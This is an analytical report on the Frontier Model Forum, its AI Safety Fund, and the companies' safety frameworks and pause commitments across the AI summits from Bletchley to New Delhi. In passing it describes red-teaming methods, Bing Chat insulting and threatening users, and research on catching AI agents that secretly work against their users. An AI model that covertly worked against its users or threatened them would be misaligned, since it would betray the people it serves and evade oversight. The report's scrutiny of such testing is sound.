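The Fund was a respectable size when it began. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the UK government offered up to £8.5 million, then about $11 million, for around 20 grants. This was close to the Fund's total, but somewhat more per grant than the Fund provided. The British money went to research on protecting society from AI harms such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, while the Fund concentrated on the models themselves.

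Other funders have since overtaken the Fund in size. The Alignment Project, a research programme led by UK AISI, the British institute launched at Bletchley, has £27 million (roughly $36 million). UK AISI reports that the programme's first round attracted more than 800 applications and produced 60 grantees. In the United States, *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* describes a public programme called AI Forge, which plans to fund several university projects a year at between $750,000 and $3 million or more each. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that one safety group, Redwood Research, received a single philanthropic grant of $36 million, three times the size of the entire Fund.

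The AI Safety Fund distributed money more slowly than the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that paid out $5.4 million to 141 recipients in the 11 months to March 2024, according to *May 2023 to March 2024* by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. The Long-Term Future Fund supported much smaller projects, with an average grant of about $38,000, but by then it had spent more than the AI Safety Fund would spend on its entire first round.

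The donors did not reveal their own research budgets when they announced the Fund, but their other gifts suggest what they could afford. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about $7.5 million, to the Alignment Project. If the four companies had supplied the AI Safety Fund's $12 million in equal shares, with nothing from the philanthropists, each would have given only $3 million. OpenAI has therefore probably given far more to the government-run programme in its own name than it gave through the joint Fund. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces another $50 million for 163 American community organisations, after the same amount the year before. Each of these two gifts was more than four times the size of the Fund, though the money is not for safety research.

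### Goodwill and independence

The Fund could be seen as a way for the firms to buy goodwill before the summit. They announced it a week before ministers met to discuss the dangers of the firms' products. The Fund had a large, round headline sum but no recipients, and one donor had not yet committed its money. The announcement helped the firms' reputations immediately, but more than half of the grant money came two years later.

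However, the firms had another reason to create the Fund, because they had pledged to the White House in July that they would help outsiders find flaws in their models. Ackerman and colleagues also cite the White House commitments as a reason for their work, and their introduction does not mention the summits. Most likely, the firms wanted such a fund anyway and chose the date with Bletchley in mind. The VCT shows that the Fund was more than a gesture, though it does not disprove the charge that the firms were buying goodwill.

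The objection about independence has become stronger. While Meridian ran the Fund, an organisation with no frontier model separated the donors from the researchers who tested their products. Now the Forum manages the money. Each director on its board works for a member firm, and four of the six firms are donors, while the philanthropic donors have no board seats. When the Forum announced the second round, it did not repeat Meridian's promise about applicants who criticise the donors.

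The philanthropists may not be a counterweight to the firms either. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and some other safety donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Chen raises this out of concern that a crash could dry up safety funding, not because the donors have favoured the firms. If Chen is right, those investments would also give the donors an interest in the companies' success.

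The grantees' record is the best evidence on the other side. SecureBio reported that models from three of the four founding firms outperformed most human experts in a sensitive field, and argued that publicly available models should not give expert guidance on the most dangerous methods. This was awkward for the firms, which had helped pay for the work, but the Forum still gave SecureBio a second grant after taking over the fund. Apollo Research, which also received a grant, is studying how to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users, and its results may also reflect badly on the donors.

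This is only limited evidence of independence. The Forum already treats biological weapons as one of its main concerns, so a study that confirms the danger suits its agenda even when the scores are uncomfortable. A grant to examine whether the firms keep their safety promises would be a harder test, and judging by their titles, none of the 11 projects does this. Bias is therefore a greater concern in the choice of subjects than in the findings. The Forum could easily publish the names of the reviewers and bring in outsiders with a binding vote.

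### Did the summits use the Fund's work?

No summit document appears to have relied on the Fund, and the timing alone would explain this for the first three summits. The Fund had no grantees at the time of the Bletchley summit, and its first grants were only about a month old by the Seoul summit.

The VCT, a grantee's work, could have been useful at the Paris summit, but its first results were published too late. In Seoul, the UK, 26 other governments and the EU had agreed to develop risk thresholds for models that might help someone build biological or chemical weapons, and to discuss them at the next summit. Applying such a threshold requires a way to measure what a model can do, and the VCT is one of the few available. Its first published results included o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, two months after Paris. New Delhi was the first summit at which governments could have used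 those results, but their declaration there no longer mentioned AI safety.

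## Bletchley 2023: the Forum attended and the companies made the promises

The UK government's final list of attendees for Bletchley contains 120 names: 27 governments, 46 academic and civil society organisations, seven multilateral bodies and 40 industry and related organisations. The Forum and its four founders account for six of the 40 industry names, because Google and Google DeepMind are listed separately.

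The Forum's invitation brought no firm into the summit that would otherwise have been absent. The same list includes another trade body, techUK, which represents the British technology industry and many companies too small to expect their own invitation. The hosts also gave techUK, but not the Forum, a part in the preparations. According to the UK government's introduction to the summit, techUK, the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute were partners for official events in October, and the results were to feed into the planning.

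### The statement on safety testing

On 2 November, the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed how to test the next generation of models. The UK government published the outcome as a statement by the chair, which the participants did not sign. It lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants. China's government was at the summit, and Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list, but the statement names none of the three.

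Five of the ten company names belong to the Forum's founders, with Google again listed twice. The other five companies, including Meta and Mistral AI, were not Forum members at the time and took part on the same terms as the founders.

The participants agreed on a division of work:

- Developers are responsible for testing their models for harmful capabilities and for fixing the problems they find.
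- Governments have a growing role in making sure that outsiders also test frontier models, before and after release, especially for risks to national security and public safety.
- Governments plan to build up their own testing capacity, share results with each other where this is safe, and work towards shared methods and eventually shared standards.

In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak presented the plan as the end of companies being left to "mark their own homework". The companies' concession was real but vague. No company promised access to a particular model by a particular date, and nobody said what would happen if a model did badly in testing.

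The statement does not mention the Forum, although standardised testing was one of the Forum's aims. It assigns the development of shared methods to governments and welcomes the new British AI Safety Institute by name.

The government's press release that day quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both welcomed the institute but did not mention the Forum. In a statement published by Google in July, Amodei had said the Forum would play "a vital role" in coordinating best practices. Press quotations are weak evidence that the firms were bypassing the Forum, but the firms were also dealing with the institute directly. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists Google DeepMind, the United States and Singapore among those that had agreed to partner with the institute.

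### Seven companies, seven safety policies

The companies made their most detailed promises before the summit. In September Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and they did so on 27 October. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names six companies. The government's page of links to the policies also lists a seventh, Inflection, which may have been late.

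Officials asked each company about nine subjects. On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what a good answer might contain, with 42 recommended practices. The guide was optional, and the government called it a "potential menu". Six of the nine subjects came from promises that many of the companies had made in July: testing, sharing information, security, reports of vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated material, and safety research. The government added the monitoring of misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which signs of danger would make it add safeguards or stop work on a model.

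The companies answered separately, as the government had asked, and the Forum submitted no joint policy. This was probably better for the public, because readers could compare Meta's answer with Anthropic's and see who had left something out. A joint text by four competitors might have contained only what the most reluctant of them would accept.

The guide's acknowledgements list those whom officials consulted, including research organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND, as well as the British Computer Society and several Oxford professors. The Forum is not listed. Officials also sent the draft to the companies that were publishing policies, so the Forum's founders could comment on it, but as individual companies.

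### Where the British definition came from

The best evidence for the Forum's influence is the wording of the summit documents. The founders' July 2023 definition of a frontier model closely resembles the British one from September, but both could have come from an earlier text. Two research papers from that year are the obvious candidates.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed tests for dangerous abilities and also loosely defined the frontier. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) asked how governments should regulate frontier models. It started from the term "foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.

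| Definition | Which models | What puts them at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | General-purpose models | Capabilities "close to, or exceeding" the average of the most capable existing models, and a difference from other models in scale, design or abilities |
| Anderljung and colleagues, early July 2023 | "Highly capable foundation models" | Possible capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety |
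| The Forum's founders, 26 July 2023 | "Large-scale machine-learning models" that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" | They "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" |
| UK government, September 2023 | "Highly capable general-purpose AI models" that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" | They "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |

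*Frontier AI Regulation* is an unlikely source for the sentence that the Forum and the British government share. Its definition depends on danger, while theirs depend only on how capable a model is. Some of its authors preferred to define the frontier by new and broad capabilities, and the paper discusses this alternative, but in different words. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* includes the basic idea of comparing a model with the best existing ones, but its wording is also different.

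The Forum's definition and the British one share two phrases that neither paper's definition contains: "can perform a wide variety of tasks", and the capabilities "present in" the most advanced models. British officials probably edited the Forum's definition. "Highly capable" could then have come from Anderljung and colleagues, and "match or exceed" from the looser standard of Shevlane and colleagues. This would fit the government's statement that it had built on several definitions. Both texts could still draw on some other document.

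The borrowing was more of words than of ideas, and the firms' employees had helped to spread the ideas before the Forum existed. Staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the authors of both papers, with a colleague from Anthropic on the first and one from Microsoft on the second. Anderljung and colleagues also thank Chris Meserole, the Forum's future director, for feedback, and note that an author's employer does not necessarily agree with the paper. Even so, by writing papers with academics and think tanks, the firms' employees could reach officials without a joint industry body. Jess Whittlestone, for example, worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and was an author of both papers. Her organisation then contributed to the government's guide, which cites *Frontier AI Regulation* in a footnote about training data.

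The borrowed sentence may have helped the firms, since a definition based on capability spares them from having a product officially classed as dangerous. But officials also had practical reasons to prefer it. Under the other approach, somebody has to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it, which Anderljung and colleagues themselves saw as a drawback.

The British departed from the Forum's version where the difference between the two sentences mattered. The British wording, "match or exceed", brought existing products into the summit's scope, and *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. The Frontier Model Forum's later membership rule also covers existing models, so the Forum moved towards the British position on this point.

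The governments did not take up the paper's stronger proposals either. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They wanted developers to register and report their work on frontier models, and they considered licences. At Bletchley, "frontier AI" became an official term without these obligations.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which is not a statement of policy, warns that the need to attract investors and users is "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". The passage is about predictions of human-level AI, but the same caution would apply to an industry body's account of which models deserve attention.

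### The red-teaming brief

The Forum's own technical contribution before the summit was a short paper, *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), released in the last week of October together with the announcement of the Fund. According to OpenAI's version of that announcement, the Forum had been working on common definitions so that researchers, governments and companies could start from the same understanding.

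The brief defines red teaming as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. After one page of this, each founder describes an exercise of its own:

- Microsoft had more than 20 of its experts look for risks in GPT-4 before adding any safeguards. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use the model, in weekly rounds.
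- OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to examine early versions of GPT-4, in fields from chemistry to law.
- Google DeepMind automated the work. One language model wrote questions, its Gopher model answered them, and a third system scored the answers. This produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies.
- Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to find out whether its models could help someone cause harm with biology. It found that models sometimes gave expert-level knowledge, and worried that serious risks might be only two or three years away.

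These exercises have little in common. Google DeepMind was mostly looking for offensive language and leaked data, while Anthropic was testing whether its model could help with biological weapons. The definition is broad enough to cover both, but it requires very little, since it does not specify who should do the testing, for how long, or what result should delay a release. Anthropic admits in its section that red teaming is "more art than science" and calls for a standard process, but the Forum did not propose one.

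The brief is also not very candid about failures. Microsoft describes its tests of Bing Chat as a useful lesson in testing both the model and the finished product, but does not mention that the chatbot insulted and threatened some of its first users in February 2023, which would have been the most instructive part of the case.

The brief seems to have had no effect on the British guide, which came out a few days later. The guide describes red teaming as looking at a system from an adversary's point of view to see how someone could compromise or misuse it, and shares no distinctive wording with the Forum's definition. It is also far more demanding, recommending that outside evaluators get enough time, versions of the model without safeguards, and the ability to retrain the model in a secure setting.

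British officials had sought advice on the subject elsewhere. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks from AI* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held on 12 September to inform the government's thinking before the summit. The guide must have been nearly finished when the Forum published its brief six weeks later.

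*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes the brief's opening remark about the "lack of clarity" over what AI red teaming means, to support its complaint that a US executive order uses the term too vaguely. The paper thus uses the brief as evidence of the confusion that the Forum had set out to reduce. The text is still on the Forum's website as an *Issue Brief*, which became the usual format for the Forum's later guidance. It was a useful first attempt at a house style, but it came too late and contained too little to contribute much to Bletchley.

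### Who did not get a seat

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns on how organisations use data, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) summarises the complaint that a few corporations were trying to shape the rules at a closed event, while the workers and communities most affected by AI had hardly any say. The signatories also thought the summit paid too much attention to speculative risks and too little to present harms.

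In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Kate Bell of the TUC cited AI systems that already influence who gets hired and fired, and said unions had been denied proper representation. The guest list supports her claim, as it includes no trade unions. British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* lists the AFL-CIO, an American federation representing 60 unions, among the signatories.

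The broader complaint about civil society is harder to defend. The 46 academic and civil society names on the guest list include sharp critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The list also includes the Alan Turing Institute, which the British Safety Council lists as a signatory of the letter, and Mozilla, which Computer Weekly lists as one.

The organisers argued that a two-day meeting needed a "small and focused discussion" among people who had already worked on the subject. For everyone else, there were the four official events, a round table with civil society groups, and question-and-answer sessions on social media. The AI Fringe, a separate series of events from 30 October to 3 November, gave a platform to groups the summit had left out. Sunak also defended the choice of subject. According to Computer Weekly, he said that people need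 not lose sleep over existential risks now, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if those risks materialised.

Limiting the number of guests was reasonable, but the limit does not explain whom the hosts invited. They invited the Forum, even though all four of its members were already coming, but no unions. The discussion would have lost very little with one fewer industry participant.

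### What a three-month-old body could have done

The Forum had no staff except a director appointed a week earlier, so it could hardly have brought a testing method to Bletchley, but it could have done smaller things. The founders' employees had agreed on a definition of red teaming and written four case studies before Meserole's appointment was public. With similar effort, they could have sent joint comments on the British guide, as other organisations that knew less about the models did. They could also have added a page to their separate safety policies, listing the practices that all four firms already followed and those on which they disagreed. Officials would have learned something that no single firm could tell them, and the firms would not have had to promise anything new.

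The founding companies may not have seen the need for a joint submission, which would have taken time to negotiate among competitors. Each already had good access to the British government in autumn 2023. Sunak had met their chief executives in person, officials were sending them drafts, and each company had its own place at the session on testing.

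## Seoul 2024: company pledges and the Forum's guidance on carrying them out

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to write its own rules for dangerous models, publish them before the Paris summit and follow them. Companies had agreed at Bletchley to let outsiders test their models.

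A frontier AI framework is a set of rules in which a company explains how it tests a model for severe risks and what it will do if the model reaches a risk threshold. Companies give these documents different names, such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) and Preparedness Framework (OpenAI).

### What the companies promised

The UK government's text of the commitments has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes:

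- Companies manage the risks of their models. They assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how they will keep risks below them.
- Companies are accountable for doing this. They assign people and resources to the work and keep their internal rules under review.
- Companies are open about it. They publish how they carry out the promises and explain what part outsiders play.

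The strictest promise, under the first outcome, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The promise has no exception for a company whose competitors are going ahead.

Otherwise the companies kept a lot of freedom. Each sets its own thresholds, and could keep every promise even if it set them so high that no model would ever reach them. Each consults its home government "as appropriate" and can withhold commercially sensitive information from the public. It can also change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

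### Signatories and guests

All six Forum members signed, including Amazon and Meta, which had joined the Forum the day before. The other ten initial signatories were Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later. Each company signed for itself, which let the governments include Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati developers, whereas a pledge by the Forum would have covered only its six American members.

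The Forum did not sign the pledges, but it was the only industry association on the UK government's list of participants, which also included all six of its members. The list had fewer than half as many industry participants as the one for Bletchley and no longer included techUK, so officials apparently found the Forum useful.

Companies did not have to attend to sign. Inflection and Zhipu.ai were among the first 16 signatories but were not on the participants list. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Tencent were on the list but did not sign that day. The governments evidently dealt with companies one by one, without needing an industry body.

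### Who wrote the pledge

The two governments did not say who had drafted the text. Computer Weekly reported that they had "secured" the commitments from the companies, but that does not establish who wrote the first draft. The wording of the commitments is better evidence of who did.

Several companies already had policies built on the central idea of deciding in advance what a dangerous model would look like and when to stop. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised a pause if the company's safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ruled out releasing a model whose risk stayed "high" after safeguards, and further developing one whose risk stayed "critical". Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit. The British government had also recommended the idea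 in October 2023, under the name "responsible capability scaling".

The text includes a second set of promises, such as red teaming, securing model weights and labeling AI-generated material, which closely follow those companies made at the White House in July 2023. Other parts look like the governments' additions, since companies had little reason to propose that their thresholds reflect advice from their home governments or fit international agreements.

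The Forum's only visible influence is in the definition of frontier AI, which still contains the phrase "can perform a wide variety of tasks". The British had probably taken that phrase from the Forum's founders in 2023. The Forum had published nothing on frameworks that officials could borrow. Its publications list shows only two briefs from before the summit, one on red teaming and one on measuring the computing power used in training.

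The Frontier Model Forum's main contribution to frontier AI frameworks came after Seoul, when it began to explain how to write and use them. In its annual report, the Forum claims "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". This overstates its role, because its own *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) traces them to late 2023 and to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

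### Two briefs before the deadline

The Frontier Model Forum announced in its August 2024 progress update that it had started work on safety frameworks. It published the first result, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, on 8 November 2024, three months before the Paris summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, half of the Forum's members, had promised frameworks but not yet published them, so the guidance could have helped them write theirs.

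The brief recommends a framework with five components: identifying severe risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, reducing the risks, and making someone responsible for all of this. Footnotes match each component to the numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text, so a company without a framework could use the brief as a checklist. The Seoul text lets companies decide which severe risks to cover, but the Forum narrowed the subject by naming chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. According to the brief, there is not yet broad agreement on other dangers, such as models that act with growing autonomy.

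The Forum's wording of the promise to stop is weaker than the governments'. According to the brief, a company without effective safeguards commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment", and a restriction can be much less than a halt. In the brief's summary table, the commitment is to pause development "or" public deployment, so a company could keep training a model and satisfy the commitment by not releasing it.

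The second brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), came out on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. It compares four kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | What triggers action | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of computing power used in training | Easy to measure | Misses small models that are dangerous and catches large ones that are harmless |
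| Risk | The estimated probability and size of the harm | Most directly linked to harm | Very hard to estimate without a history of accidents |
| Capability | A particular ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen | Easier to measure than risk, and closer to the harm than compute | Ignores how people will actually use the model |
| Outcome | The model could make a defined disaster possible, through a set of scenarios | Connects abilities to real harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to write and test |

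The Forum considers capability thresholds a good compromise and notes that most companies use them. The brief appeared too late to help anyone meet the deadline. Its source for outcome thresholds is an announcement Meta had made four days earlier, so the Forum was describing work that one of its members had already finished.

### One threshold, from definition to response

Between April and August 2025 the Forum published four technical reports, on testing, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. They are much more detailed than the briefs. The threshold for biological weapons best shows how the steps fit together, because all six member firms had a version of it.

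The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives the common definition. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources. The firms agreed on roughly that much in May 2025, but differed on who these people are and what the other resources are:

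| Firm | Who receives the help | What the firm compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | Online resources as they were in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
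| Microsoft | Someone with low skill, at its "critical" level | Tools available now, including open models |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |

Whether a model crosses a risk threshold can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose that novices succeed at some dangerous task 10% of the time with the internet of 2023, and that three successive models raise this to 15%, 20% and 25%. If a firm treats a rise of ten percentage points as significant, the second model crosses the threshold when compared with the 2023 baseline, but none of the three does when each is compared with the best model already available.

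The Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep", but it also worries that a fixed comparison would hold back a careful firm while others release equally capable models with fewer safeguards. It does not say which comparison to use. It also leaves "significantly" undefined and admits that developers have to use their judgement. Two member firms could therefore get the same result from the same test on the same model and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

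The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three methods a firm can use to find out what a model can do. The least demanding is to compare the new model with an older one that the firm already considers safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology tests, the firm can stop there. If not, it can test the model on bottlenecks, the steps that experts expect a novice to fail at, such as laboratory technique. The Virology Capabilities Test provides evidence of this kind. If the model seems able to get a novice past every bottleneck, the firm can simulate a large part of a biological attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it, and compare how well the two groups do.

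In its biosafety brief, the Forum advises firms to combine several tests, because a single test is rarely conclusive. It does not specify how much evidence is enough and concedes that nobody knows yet.

A firm whose model crosses the threshold moves on to safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) sorts them into five groups:

- Remove dangerous knowledge, for example by filtering the training data. This also removes useful biology, and users may be able to put the knowledge back.
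- Train the model to refuse dangerous requests.
- Monitor what users ask and what the model answers, and block what looks dangerous.
- Limit who can use the model, for example to people whose identity the firm has checked.
- Help others defend themselves, for example by warning governments about new threats.

The firm then tries to defeat its own safeguards and estimates how much risk is left. It needs a second threshold for how much remaining risk it will accept. If the risk is below this threshold, the firm can release the model. Otherwise, it has to improve the safeguards or hold the model back. Monitoring and identity checks are of little use when anyone can download a model's weights, so a firm that publishes its weights has fewer ways to get below the second threshold.

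Outsiders can check any of these steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes outsiders who verify the firm's own tests from those who test the model with their own methods and those who supply expertise the firm lacks. Tests with independent methods are the most valuable to the public, because they can reveal dangers the firm did not think of or preferred not to look for. The Forum thinks outside assessment is particularly valuable for models near a threshold, but recommends it only "where appropriate" and describes its members' practices "rather than prescribed standards".

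### Which companies kept the promise

The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks within about a week of it. By April, 12 companies had published one, according to the Frontier Model Forum. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted 12 in December. The deadline therefore seems to have prompted mainly companies that were close to publishing anyway.

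It is harder to say how many companies were on time, because some published incomplete documents. xAI first published a draft, then released its final version only in August 2025, without the draft's specific capability thresholds. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

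Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed grades in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study carried out at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop safety rules. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, and up to 100% for a full and firm commitment.

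| Company | Forum member? | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | No | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% |
| Nvidia | No | 16% |
| xAI | No | 16% |
| Magic | No | 11% |
| Naver | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | 8% |

All six Forum members published a framework, but only six of the other 14 signatories did. 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not published one, and the study does not classify IBM or Samsung. The members' frameworks also scored higher, averaging 24% against 14% for the six from other signatories.

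Membership probably explains little of this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Forum issued any guidance on the subject. Without these two, the members' average falls to about 19%, and the gap shrinks by half. The remaining members are among the richest companies in the world and can afford large policy teams. The Forum also admits only firms that already take an interest in safety, so its members would probably have done better than average without joining.

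G42 of the United Arab Emirates, the best-scoring company outside the Forum, wrote its framework with help from SaferAI, which discloses this conflict of interest. G42's score may also show that a company can produce a fairly good framework by working closely with people who know what a good one contains. Amazon and Microsoft scored lower, even though they had access to the Forum's experts.

The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but Google DeepMind has ranked higher in broader ratings that include research and model cards.

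### Did the guidance change any framework?

Any influence the Forum had would be easiest to see in the frameworks that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft wrote after its brief of November 2024. All three cover most of the components in the brief, but the companies could have taken these directly from the Forum's own sources, which were the Seoul text and its members' existing frameworks.

The agreement on a biological threshold is a more promising case. The Forum had brought together its members' biosafety experts since 2024, and these meetings may have helped the firms settle on similar definitions. However, the firms had already published their thresholds when the Forum described the consensus in May 2025. A joint body should be able to remove the remaining differences, such as whether firms compare a model with the tools of 2021, 2023 or today.

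The Forum calls its report on thresholds a survey of common practice and does not claim to be setting rules. Stelling and colleagues class the Forum's work as descriptive, alongside similar overviews by METR and the British AI Safety Institute.

A footnote in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, lists the Forum's technical reports among the sources that informed the framework, together with the British guide of 2023 and documents by METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has also changed its biological threshold since the Forum's comparison and now measures a model's help against a world without generative AI, which fills the gap in the table above. The Forum had discussed this problem at length, so its work may have contributed to the change. But it had not recommended a particular solution, and Google doesn't explain why it changed the threshold.

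The guidance is still useful. Before 2025, officials and new companies that wanted to understand frameworks had to compare documents from firms that each used different terms. The Forum's reports explain the common structure and discuss its weaknesses fairly openly. In February 2026 the Forum added *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, which applies the same approach to cyberattacks.

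The Forum could have asked more of its members. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, 20 percentage points more than Anthropic, if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 companies had written on each subject. The Forum, whose members included six of the 12, could have identified these provisions and asked every member to adopt them or explain publicly why not. But most of its directors worked for member companies, so they would have been voting to have their own employers criticized.

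### The promise to stop, in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* lists a change in this version among the things Anthropic should reverse. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also thinks companies' frameworks in general have "weak teeth".

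According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. All four companies are Forum members, so membership did not stop them from weakening or dropping these commitments.

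There had been signs of this in June 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum quoted clauses from its members' frameworks that tied safeguards to what competitors did. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another company released a similarly capable model without comparable protections. Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Both promised to remain more careful than the competitor, but a company can keep that promise while lowering its own standards.

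Under such a clause in Google's current framework, a model can reach the biological threshold and Google can still decide to release it, partly because other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. The reasoning is that one more such model adds little risk. This may be true of each release, but the total risk can keep rising if every company reasons this way. The framework also requires safeguards against misuse only for releasing a model to outsiders, not for developing it further, although Google separately considers whether the model is secure against theft.

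These clauses are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which is about whether a company can keep risks below its thresholds and makes no allowance for competitors. The sentence that lets the companies' approaches evolve is about how they meet the three outcomes, so it would be a stretch for them to cite it as permission to abandon one of the main promises. There is no official answer on whether the clauses are consistent with the promise, because the governments never appointed anyone to judge.

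The companies do have a serious argument against pausing alone. A firm that does so may lose its influence over the technology while less careful competitors carry on, and the world may be no safer. This is a reason to pause together, and the Forum is an obvious place to discuss how, because its members include most of the leading American developers and it had described the pause as "a key requirement" of the Seoul commitments. Yet none of the titles on its publications list up to July 2026 is about pausing. Antitrust law may be part of the reason, since an agreement among competitors to hold back products could be illegal. A joint pause by its members would also not bind xAI or the Chinese developers.

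Meanwhile, legislators have made part of the Seoul pledge compulsory. When the companies made the pledge, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report, said that regulation would have to accompany it, as Computer Weekly reported. Stelling and colleagues describe two laws that now refer to frameworks:

- California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. A company that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation.
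- The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

The laws apply to a company whether or not it belongs to the Forum or signed in Seoul. They also give companies a reason to promise less, because if a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, its lawyers will prefer "we may consider a pause" to "we will pause". Many of the frameworks already contain such language, and all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its main policy. A company with two such documents can keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where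 it is free to withdraw them.

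## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: the Forum when summits turned from safety to economic benefit

The frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, so the Forum had a good reason to be there. But the French hosts cared most about public interest AI, sustainability and access, and the Forum had little to offer on any of these. It held a side event about frameworks instead.

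### The side event in Paris

The Forum called its event "Securing the Future of AI: Harmonizing Frameworks and Approaches". According to the Forum's annual report, the event began with the core components of a framework, which the Forum had set out in a brief three months earlier. The panelists then discussed open questions about designing and applying frameworks, and possible steps towards common standards across countries. The report does not record what they concluded.

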